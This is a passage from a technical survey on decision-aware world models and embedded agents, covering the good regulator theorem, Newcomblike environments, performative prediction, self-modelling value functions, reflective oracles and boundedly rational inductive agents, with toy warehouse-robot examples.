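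The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and fully observed, that its rules do not change, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. An open stairwell violates the last condition. The theorem also allows large relative errors about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101 may be off by 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so an agent that is competent by this standard could know almost nothing about a rare disaster.

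*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. Its proof covers agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and agents that see only part of the state. A version for deterministic agents needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences, and the error shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

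The result for partly hidden worlds holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. The agent can therefore succeed without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. A penalty for taking longer might also make the result false, because the proof lets the agent wander at random until it reaches the right state. Most guarantees for decision-aware models use discounted rewards, which impose such a penalty, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

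### The good regulator theorem

The claim that successful control requires a model is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper called "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". In their setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. The goal is to minimise the outcome's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

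John Wentworth's essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* argues that Conant and Ashby prove far less than their paper's title claims. They show that the best regulator without needless randomness always gives the same response to the same state, and they count this as modelling the system. By that standard, a device that copies its input is a model. Richens and colleagues add that a device that gives the same response to everything is also a model.

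In Wentworth's repair, the regulator has to store information before it knows its task. It receives data X about the system and stores a summary M. It then receives a second input Y, which determines the "game" it has to play, and chooses its action from M and Y alone. Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays every game optimally and that M contains as little information as possible.

Suppose X gives a robot the probability that a parcel is on the left shelf, and this probability is sometimes 0.6 and sometimes 0.9. If the robot's only possible task is to search the more likely shelf, it should go left in both cases, so M does not need to distinguish them. Now suppose the robot could also be given a task in which going left is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.75. The two cases then call for different actions, so M has to distinguish them.

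Wentworth calls a set of games sufficiently rich if any two different probability distributions over the system's states require different actions in at least one game. For such a set, M must separate cases with different distributions, and because M is as small as possible, it merges cases with the same distribution. M is therefore equivalent to the posterior, the full probability distribution over the system's state given X.

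The proof also shows that if the set of games is not rich, M can leave out every distinction that doesn't affect a decision, which is what decision-aware modelling aims to do. But Wentworth's posterior is the correct one for the system, and the theorem describes how much of it the regulator must remember, not how an embedded agent could obtain it.

### Declaring what a model is for

Few agents need to be ready for every game. A reader of the essay *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which extends the original result to regulators with incomplete information, objects that a room thermostat keeps the temperature steady without modelling or learning anything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) acknowledges that even a very versatile agent's model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

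If the designer knows the possible goals in advance, a small model can be enough to prepare for them. For a fixed policy, values add up in the same way as rewards. If the reward is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, the value is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the policy's values for the two parts. A model that gives every deterministic policy the right value for both parts is therefore good enough for any weights the owner chooses. The warehouse robot can handle any weights on deliveries and the one light with a model of just the parcel and that light. This model has four states and 24 free probabilities, and it can leave out the other nine lights.

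*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers state such limits in a "decision contract". They would list the tasks a model serves, the policies it covers, the actions it accepts, how far ahead it predicts, and the outcomes by which to judge it. They would also state whether users may rely on the model for prediction, for comparing policies or for finding new ones. The proposal draws on value equivalence.

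Under the proposed tests, developers would check the model on four groups of policies: those that produced its training data, fixed policies of varying strength, policies that lead to unfamiliar situations, and policies found by optimising inside the model. For the last group they would measure the exploitability gap,

(value of the chosen policy in the model) − (its value in the real environment).

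Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty works on using world models to train or evaluate policies, or to generate training data, and found essentially none that reported this gap.

The gap would expose the robot that ignores the penalty for using its light, where it is 4.19 − (−1.05), or about 5.2, but not the error about the two docks. The robot with that error hands over its parcel at the near dock, which is worth 1 both in the model and in reality, so the gap is zero even though the robot gets 8 less than it could have. Yu and colleagues also recommend comparing the agent with a strong reference policy where one is available. This would reveal the loss, but only if someone had already found out by other means that carrying the parcel to the far dock is worthwhile.

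## Can such a model describe a world that responds to the agent's policy?

So far, changing the policy has not changed the rules of the world. A robot could be wrong about a policy it had never tried, but its chance of success when it tried to fetch a parcel did not depend on how often it chose to fetch in such situations. In a policy-dependent environment, that chance can depend on how often the robot chooses to fetch, because something in the world responds to the policy itself.

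*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers compare careful and aggressive driving by picking one style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer trips. The developers then make every car careful. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and begin to cut them off, so trips take much longer than the experiment predicted and some of the safety benefit disappears.

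An ordinary model gives the next-state probabilities as p(s′|s, a) and the reward as r(s, a). Its prediction for braking is the same whether a car always brakes in that situation or brakes only half the time. Bell and colleagues add the policy π as an input, giving p(s′|s, a, π) and r(s, a, π), and call the result a Newcomblike decision process.

A model does not always need the extra input. If other drivers react only to what they have seen this car do, a model can include the car's record in its state. A model without the extra input fails when drivers respond to more than that record, for example because they have met other cars with the same software. The world may even respond to things the agent never does. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, studies environments that can simulate the agent and react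 to its hypothetical behaviour.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard example of a world that responds to a policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with small payoffs. An open box contains 1, and a closed box contains either 10 or nothing. The agent can take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts 10 in the closed box if it predicts one-boxing and leaves the box empty otherwise.

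| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 11 | 1 |

The predictor reads the agent's policy with accuracy a, which lies between 0.5 (guessing) and 1 (perfect). If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability

q = (2a − 1)p + (1 − a).

An agent that always one-boxes faces q = a and earns 10a on average. An agent that always two-boxes faces q = 1 − a and earns 10(1 − a) + 1 = 11 − 10a. The two averages are equal when a = 0.55, and one-boxing earns more at any higher accuracy. With a = 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 2.

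A learner might estimate each action's average reward from experience and shift towards the better action. Such a learner treats q as fixed, so it compares 10q for one-boxing with 10q + 1 for two-boxing. With a = 0.9, it finds the following:

| Probability of one-boxing | Average reward when it one-boxes | Average reward when it two-boxes | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
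| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Two-boxing looks better by exactly 1 in every row, so the learner moves down the table until it earns 2. Its estimates are always accurate for its current policy. Under causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, the learner's reasoning is correct, because the choice cannot change what is already in the box. But the benchmark here is the reward a policy earns, and by that measure the learner ends up with the worst policy available.

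A decision-aware model trained only on the current policy's data would make the same mistake. At p = 0.5 it would correctly value the current policy at 5.5, but it would predict 5 for always one-boxing, which actually earns 9, and 6 for always two-boxing, which actually earns 2.

Yet an ordinary model can give the correct value for every policy in this problem. Suppose it assigns a fixed reward of 9 to one-boxing and 2 to two-boxing. The value of one-boxing with probability p is then 9p + 2(1 − p), which matches the last column in every row. The model is properly value equivalent for all policies, although it misstates what each action earns under a mixed policy. Bell and colleagues similarly note that an ordinary decision process can describe a predictor that foresees the action itself with fixed accuracy. The learner fails in Newcomb's problem because of how it gathers and uses its data,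 even though a better model was available to it.

This works only because the policy's value is a straight-line function of p. In another puzzle, Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death reads the traveller's policy and picks a city with the same probabilities. The traveller earns 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise, so staying with probability p is worth

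10 × 2p(1 − p) = 20p(1 − p).

The traveller's expected reward is 0 for choosing either option with certainty and 5 for tossing a coin. In a model with one fixed reward per action, expected reward is a straight-line function of the probability of choosing one option, so it cannot match all three values. Such a model also always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, whereas the traveller has to randomise to get the highest expected reward.

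### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action in each state and come to prefer the actions with the highest estimates. They prove that if such an agent's policy converges and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be strongly ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is among the best available given that the agent is following that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is strongly ratifiable.

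If the agent stops exploring, its estimates for the actions it has abandoned may stay wrong. The policy it converges to then only has to be weakly ratifiable, which means that all the actions the agent still takes have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same state qualifies, including one-boxing, so an agent that explores too little might end up with the better policy by luck.

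Sometimes no ratifiable policy of either kind performs well. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses action 1 with probability x and action 2 otherwise. Action 1 earns 1 − 100(x − ½)², and action 2 earns 1 less. The best policy has x = 0.505 and earns about 0.5. But action 1 earns more than action 2 at every x, so an agent that explores enough can converge only to x = 1, where it earns −24.

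Convergence can also fail altogether. In Death in Damascus, the best policy, and the only strongly ratifiable one, is to choose a city by tossing a fair coin. An agent that takes its favourite action except when it occasionally explores cannot give both cities equal probability on any given day, so its policy never settles. Even if it visits both cities equally often in the long run, Death can predict its favourite each day. With 1% exploration, the agent's average reward is about 0.2 per day, compared with 5 for the fair coin.

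Softmax agents, which give higher probabilities to actions with higher estimates, can mix actions more evenly. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5, the best policy is to flee with probability 2/3, and the softmax agents reliably found it when they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct another problem in which even these agents almost surely never converge. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors where losing had a penalty of 10 and the opponent copied the agent's probabilities, agents swung between actions in ever longer cycles, much like the coin with doubling runs.

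Bell and colleagues expect that in most real situations, only part of the world responds to the agent's policy. Most of a car's surroundings, for example, respond to what the car does rather than to its policy.

### When the agent's actions choose its data

A wrong model can get into a similar loop in a world whose rules are fixed. The agent's actions determine which data it collects, the data determine which of its wrong models fits best, and that model determines its next actions. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where this loop can come to rest. They measure how badly a model θ fits by

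K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × KL(true outcomes of x, outcomes of x under θ),

where σ(x) is the probability that the agent takes action x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Errors about actions that the agent never takes have no weight. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's strategy is optimal according to its beliefs, and those beliefs include only models with the lowest K for that strategy. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their finite setting has such an equilibrium, and that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners converges, it converges to one.

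One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first test and then sees their second. Both scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the feedback has no effect. The instructor wants high second scores but loses reputation for dishonest feedback, in proportion to how far the first score was from average. The best policy is to praise scores above 0 and criticise those below.

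The instructor, however, overlooks regression to the mean. She assumes that a student's second score equals the first plus an effect of the feedback and some noise. Suppose she begins by criticising the students who score below average and praising the rest. The criticised students average −0.80 on the first test and 0 on the second, so criticism seems to raise scores by 0.80. For the same reason, praise seems to lower them by 0.80. She therefore starts to criticise some students who scored slightly above average.

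If the penalty for dishonest feedback is 1.81 times the first score, she settles on criticising everyone who scores below 1, or 84% of students. Those students then improve by 0.29 on average, while the ones she praises fall by 1.53. Criticism therefore appears to be better by 1.81, which is exactly the penalty for criticising a student who scored 1, so she has no reason to change her policy. The penalties for needless criticism average about 0.28 per student, but her data continue to support the policy.

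A decision-aware loss would not help her. Her payoff depends on the expected second score, so such a loss would penalise squared errors in that expectation. The same two effects minimise this loss when it is averaged over the students she criticises and those she praises. Data from feedback given at random would help. Both groups would then average 0 on the first test, both effects would be estimated as zero, and the same wrong model would recommend honesty. But once she acted on that advice and refitted the model to the new results, the error would return.

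With other wrong models, the agent never settles on one action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 and sell 34 units, earning 68, or charge 10 and sell 2 units, earning 20. The seller considers only demand lines that are flatter than the true one. If the seller charges 2 for a long time, the best-fitting line correctly predicts 34 sales at that price but wrongly predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, which would earn 100. If the seller charges 10 for a long time, every best-fitting line predicts higher earnings at 2. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 otherwise.

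### Stable and optimal models

Predictions can also change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two goals for a predictive model. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that result from its use. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

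The difference appears in one of their examples, which we can read as a story about loans. A bank forecasts that borrowers in a favoured group will repay with probability 0.5 + θ. Their true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, because a better forecast gets them better terms. A second group is the mirror image, with minus signs in place of the plus signs. If the bank minimises squared error, then

θ(stable) = μ/(1 − ε) and θ(optimal) = μ/(1 − 2ε).

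Let μ and ε both be 0.2. If the bank starts at θ = 0 and keeps refitting the model to the latest data, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the bank forecasts 75% for the favoured group, and 75% repay. The optimal θ is 1/3, at which the bank forecasts 83% but only 77% repay. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188 at θ = 0.25, because the more extreme forecasts make the outcomes more predictable.

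Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. If the data respond more strongly, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one available. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example that has an optimal model but no stable one, because the data change abruptly at a threshold.

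In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) extend the idea to agents whose policy changes both rewards and transitions. They call a policy stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, and they show that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy under suitable conditions. In Newcomb's problem, the stable policy is to two-box, although one-boxing earns more when the predictor is accurate enough.

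Decision-aware learners such as MuZero similarly collect data with recent policies, fit a model, plan with it and repeat. The papers on performative learning do not discuss value equivalence, but their results seem to apply here. If each model is accurate about the current environment and the planner assumes that this environment will stay the same, the process can converge only to a stable policy, however good the model's loss function is.

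### Predicting returns from whole policies

Decision-aware modelling has a good reply to all this. The agent could learn a function F that takes a whole policy and returns its expected reward:

F(π) ≈ V(π), where V(π) is what π earns in the world that responds to π.

F is as decision-aware as a model can be, because it contains only what the agent needs to choose between policies. Policy emulators have the same aim in ordinary environments. F also avoids part of the irreflexivity problem, because it only has to record that one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 2. The agent can learn these payoffs without knowing how the predictor works.

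Bell and colleagues suggest this approach and cite *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020), in which Harb, Schaul and colleagues built such a function for ordinary tasks. Their network receives a "fingerprint" of the policy, made up of the policy's responses to a small set of artificial states. Training adjusts these states so that the responses reveal as much as possible about the policy's return. The agent can then improve a policy by following the slope of the predicted return upward, without acting in the world. On Cart Pole, the researchers trained the network only on policies that scored at most 30 out of 100, and this search still found policies that scored close to the maximum.

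This took a lot of experience: 100 episodes for each of 1,000 policies on Cart Pole, and 500 episodes for each of 2,000 policies, or a million episodes, on a simulated swimmer. The method also can't learn from an episode until it ends. *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the function a state as well as the policy, and can train it from single steps. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) reports that feeding in a policy's raw parameters scales poorly to large networks and that fingerprints work better. In a policy-dependent world, a fingerprint must also capture whatever the world responds to, which may include the agent's behaviour in situations that seldom or never occur.

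An ordinary model needs less data because every policy that brakes in a given state can use the same observations of braking there. This sharing is no longer justified if the world depends on the policy. In the worst case, one policy out of N earns 1 and the rest earn 0, with nothing to indicate which. A learner then has to try (N + 1)/2 policies on average to find it. With two actions in each of ten situations, there are 1,024 deterministic policies, so the learner would need about 512 trials. The warehouse with ten lights has 2²⁰⁴⁸ deterministic policies, which would make the search infeasible.

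Learning is feasible if the environment responds similarly to similar policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm that provably finds a nearly optimal policy rather than a merely stable one. The algorithm makes small random changes to the current policy, measures each altered policy's return in the environment that policy produces, and uses the differences in return to estimate how to improve the current policy. To come within ε of the optimum, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many.

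The guarantee requires the world to respond smoothly and the agent to visit every state often enough. The objective must also include a bonus for randomness that is large relative to the world's response, so an agent that maximises it may give up some ordinary reward. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers often settle for stability because it is easier to find and certify. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that when the world responds only in part, the data that do not respond make an optimal model easier to find.

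### Is decision-awareness at fault?

The limitation comes from the standard formalism. Proper value equivalence only requires a model to give each policy its correct value, and this definition still makes sense when the value includes the world's response to the policy. The core of the optimality proof also holds, because it only requires correct values for the policy that is best in the model and the one that is best in the world. A decision-aware model that takes only states and actions as inputs fails because it lacks the policy as an input, and a fully detailed model with the same inputs would fail too. The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues tested on Newcomb's problem chose the better policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but its model took the policy as an input and included the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start.

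Other parts of the theory must also change. The model must be accurate for randomised policies, because the only optimal policy in Death in Damascus is randomised. The best policy can depend on where the agent starts. Bell and colleagues also note that the Bellman optimality equation, which lets a planner choose the best action one state at a time, no longer holds. A model can describe Death's prediction as a fictional first step in which the traveller's policy picks a city. The real choice follows, and the reward is 10 if the two cities differ. This gives every policy its correct value of 20p(1 − p). But an ordinary planner would pick Damascus in the first step and Aleppo in the second, and wrongly expect to earn 10. The planner has to use the same probabilities in both steps, so it must compare whole policies.

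An agent that learns during its life also has trouble measuring a policy's return. Suppose it one-boxes for a week as a trial and plans to two-box afterwards if that looks better. A predictor that sees only this week's probabilities will respond as if the agent were a committed one-boxer, but one that has read the agent's code will recognize the trial and may respond to what the agent will do next. In the second case, the agent's real policy includes its learning rule, so it cannot try out a different policy without changing how it learns.

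## Can such a model account for the agent's own computation?

An agent that learns while it acts keeps changing its own policy, and the computation behind those changes is part of the world. The standard reinforcement learning setup leaves this computation out. The environment stays fixed while the agent plans, the value function assumes that the policy will not change, and nothing can alter the program that chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI, which assumes that nothing will overwrite its policy, to a person playing a video game, who only watches the screen and presses buttons. But a warehouse robot's processor draws on the same battery as its wheels, and a technician can open the case and change the code.

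### Planning takes time

Suppose a parcel is passing the robot on a conveyor belt. The robot can try to catch it, which is worth 10 if it succeeds, or collect it later from the end of the belt, which is always worth 6. The chance of a successful catch starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 for every second the robot spends planning. After t seconds, trying to catch the parcel has an expected value of 10(1 − 0.2t), for t up to 5.

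| Seconds spent planning | Value of catching | Value of collecting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Catch |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | Catch |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Collect |

A model of the world as it was when planning began gives a value of 10 for catching the parcel and 6 for the alternative, which is correct if the robot acts at once. But if the robot searches for three seconds and then tries to catch the parcel, it gets 4 on average, when it could have had 6. A large search may also fill the robot's memory and displace observations that it will need later.

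If planning always takes three seconds, the designer can start the search from the state predicted for three seconds ahead. The problem is harder if the robot can choose how long to search, because working out the best length also takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that the statistician I. J. Good had distinguished perfect rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes into account the time and effort spent thinking. Their own criterion, bounded optimality, selects the program that does best among those the machine can run. In the example, a program that catches the parcel without searching earns 10, and one that searches for three seconds and then collects it earns 6, so the comparison already includes the delay.

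This criterion resembles decision-aware modeling because it needs only the return of each program. However, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that it moves the decision from the agent to the designer, and that finding the best program is hard in general.

### A value function as a self-summary

Decision-aware models offer a promising solution to the rest of the problem, because a planner may not need the complete self-model that Demski and Garrabrant rule out. It can search a few steps ahead and then estimate the value of the state it reaches, as MuZero does. That single number covers everything the agent will do afterwards, including its later searches, so the planner never has to simulate its own planning.

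An ordinary value function, however, describes an agent that keeps its present policy. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step in a familiar aisle. In a new aisle it would earn 0.2 per step at first and, after five steps of practice, 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, staying in the familiar aisle is worth 6. Under the robot's present policy the new aisle is worth only 2, but for a robot that learns it is worth

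0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) + 0.9⁵ × 10 ≈ 6.7.

The robot should move, yet a perfectly accurate value function for its present policy tells it to stay.

The designer could train the value function on the returns the robot actually gets as it develops. Its input must then include what the robot has learned so far, because the new aisle is worth less to a beginner than to an expert. This reduces the saving from predicting a single number. An agent with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible internal states, and a table with a separate value for each would not fit into n bits, so the agent has to summarise its own memory as well as the world. A counter of practice steps is enough in this example, but only because the robot's progress is so regular.

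Damage to the hardware is a similar case. Suppose a dusty aisle gives a reward of 1.2 per step and a clean one gives 1, but each step in the dust has a 1% chance of ruining the robot's memory, after which the robot receives no reward. With γ = 0.99, the clean aisle is worth 100. The dusty aisle would be worth 120 without the risk, but the risk lowers its value to 1.2/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 60. To get this right, a model needs only one extra variable, "working" or "ruined", and no description of the circuits.

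The 1% figure is hard to learn because a robot with a ruined memory cannot record what happened to it. The designer might get the figure from other robots. A subtler fault could leave the robot running but change its stored value for the dusty aisle from 60 to 120. The robot would then prefer the dusty aisle, and a planner that relies on that stored value has nothing to check it against.

### An agent computed by its world

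Lewandowski and colleagues model agents as finite automata running inside a larger computation, and prove a condition under which the usual separation between agent and world still holds. Suppose the world takes k steps while the agent completes one cycle of observing, updating its memory and acting. The separation holds if the agent's input contains everything outside its memory that could affect that memory during those k steps. The agent is then equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a world whose full state the agent cannot see. This world has infinitely many possible states, but the agent's inner workings need no special treatment.

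The condition is hard to meet. In the Game of Life, each cell depends on its eight neighbours, so its state after k steps depends on every cell up to k squares away. If the agent's memory is a block of 100 × 100 cells and k is 10, the input must include all 4,400 surrounding cells (120² − 100²). A real robot's sensors do not register everything that can affect its circuits. A power surge or a technician can change its memory without the camera recording the cause, and the equivalence then no longer applies.

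The result allows for a fixed planning delay, since the world may take many steps during each of the agent's steps. But as Lewandowski and colleagues note, such an agent generally cannot observe or act on the world at the world's timescale.

They also trained agents to keep learning about themselves. Each agent received only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and had no outside world or task. A linear predictor estimated the discounted sum of the agent's future actions, which makes it a value function with actions in place of rewards. The policy was trained to maximize interactivity, which is the error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus the error of a copy that kept learning. A high score requires behaviour that the frozen copy predicts poorly and the learning copy predicts well.

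Policies built from deep networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, could not sustain interactivity, and their actions lost any predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which have no such units, sustained it. Their actions formed shifting waves that a fixed linear predictor could follow only locally. Adding layers raised interactivity a lot, and widening them raised it slightly.

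The networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that unstable training may partly explain the gap between the two kinds of network. The experiment shows that a simple self-summary can keep up with a changing policy, at least when training rewards the policy for being learnable. It cannot show that ordinary tasks require constant relearning, because a frozen predictor scores zero by definition.

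### Putting the agent into its own hypotheses

A more ambitious approach is to restore the grain of truth, so that the agent's hypotheses include a world with the agent in it. The main tool is the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a program, run on a given input, will output 1 with a probability greater than a given number p. The program may itself consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if the two are equal.

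Meulemans and colleagues use an example to show why the oracle's random answers are needed. A program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes is wrong because the program then always outputs 0, and always answering no is wrong because it then always outputs 1. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the probability is exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

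Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein then used them to build a class of environments, some of which contain Bayesian agents that plan over that same class. They proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although in general nobody can tell when it has settled.

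Leike and colleagues kept the agent separate from its environment. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their embedded Bayesian agents have hypotheses about whole universes, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent updates on both. If ρ is the agent's overall prediction and υ is the true universe, their version of the merging-of-opinions theorem states that

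D(ρ, υ | history) → 0 with probability 1,

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that ρ and υ give to any future event. The agent comes to predict itself, its surroundings and any other agents in them.

The theorem assumes a grain of truth, which means that for some constant c above zero, ρ gives every history at least c times its true probability. To plan, the agent also needs what Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. It must give every possible history and action a nonzero probability. Otherwise, it could not predict what would follow from an action it was sure it would never take.

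Two hypothesis classes contain universes with such agents inside. One uses reflective oracles and allows planning without any time limit. The other uses a new oracle that answers questions about ρ itself. It more naturally handles programs that never finish, but it requires all agents to share one prior and permits only approximate planning to a finite depth. Both require unlimited computing power.

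Some of these agents also use a value function as a self-summary. Ordinary training estimates the reward the present policy will earn, whereas these agents estimate the reward ρ predicts they will earn, including the effect of improvements they have yet to make. An accurate ρ would value the new aisle at 6.7. Meulemans and colleagues liken the method to MuZero and explain why a shallow search might be enough. If the self-model has learned to imitate an agent that plans k steps ahead, planning another k steps on top of it gives a horizon of 2k steps, and repeating the process extends the horizon further.

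For any fixed depth k, there is a computable environment and a version of the standard simplicity prior for which the agent provably never converges to the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. The agent does converge if the depth grows without limit and the planning errors shrink to zero, but then the computation also grows without limit.

Predicting its own actions can help an agent cooperate, because an agent that faces an exact copy of itself can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. The same reasoning can also trap an agent in one policy. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step and believes that acting differently would be a sign that it lives in a universe where all later rewards are zero. It never acts differently, so its predictions are always right and it never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any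 environment and any deterministic policy, some set of beliefs will keep an agent on that policy in this way.

Without an oracle, even prediction can fail, as it did for Wyeth and Hutter's variant of AIXI in a world where its reward was just its last action. That agent weights its hypotheses by how well they predicted its actions as well as its rewards, so an unlucky sequence of actions can keep lowering the weight of hypotheses that contain the correct rule. A learner that recorded only the average reward for each action would learn the rule after trying both actions once, because it does not have to predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter do not discuss such learners, which would do badly in Newcomb's problem. In this world, though, the comparison favours decision-aware models.

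Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective oracles as an excellent approach to embeddedness. Their main reservation is that it is unclear how an agent without computational limits would reason about improving itself.

### Acting on an unfinished computation

An agent without an oracle often has to act before it has finished calculating. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. The agent cannot compute that digit in any reasonable time. If it can do no better than guess between 0 and 1, it should value the bet at 0.5 and take the 0.6.

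This estimate is not a good one under value equivalence. The true expected reward of the bet is the digit itself, so an exactly value-equivalent model would have to contain the digit. Under approximate value equivalence, an estimate of 0.5 has an error of 0.5, and for a single decision the bound then allows a loss of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the largest loss possible. The theory defines error relative to the true value, even when the agent has not had time to work that value out.

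Ordinary probability theory has the same gap. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that its laws require equal probabilities for logically equivalent statements, even though an agent may need a lot of computation to discover the equivalence. Logical induction addresses this problem by assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, but it gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

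Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the need for a full world model. Their boundedly rational inductive agent faces a series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis consists only of a recommended option and a promised reward for each decision. The agent also estimates the reward of its own choice, and it must meet two conditions:

1. On average, its estimates must not exceed its rewards in the long run.
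2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises must grow without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a known amount x and a bet on a new, remote digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x. Following it always earns that amount, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent cannot predict the digits, this hypothesis earns more than it promises in the tests, so the estimate must also be at least 1/2 in the limit. By the first condition, the agent must earn what it estimates. To do so, it must almost always take the bet when x is below 1/2 and take x when x is above 1/2.

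To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues run an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is lower. The highest bidder decides the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that starts with a balance of 2, promises 0.9 and earns only 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins. After three wins its balance is 0.8, too low to bid 0.9. A small allowance, which shrinks over time but never runs out, gives every hypothesis further chances.

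The agent needs modest computation compared with an oracle. If every hypothesis runs within a given time limit, the agent exceeds that limit by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, the agent itself cannot run within the limit. It therefore lies outside its own hypothesis class, as irreflexivity would suggest, but the guarantee still holds because it does not require any hypothesis to describe the agent.

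The rewards also come from real actions, so they reflect any loss caused by delay. If the agent takes three seconds over every decision, tests of a hypothesis that selects catching the parcel and predicts the full reward will yield less than predicted.

The guarantee does not bound regret. Suppose one option always pays 1/2, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it chooses the second. An agent that could work out everything in advance would face a contradiction, because knowing its choice would give it a reason to choose differently. The boundedly rational agent learns to choose the first option almost every time. Its regret is still 1/2 per round, because the other option would have paid 1, but no deterministic agent can do better.

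For an embedded agent, it matters more that the guarantee holds only in the limit and covers only the reward from the present decision. A warehouse robot built this way would have to test any hypothesis that kept predicting a high reward for entering an open stairwell, and the guarantee would not count the rewards the robot lost in every later round.

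## How does infra-Bayesianism let a hypothesis leave parts of the world open?

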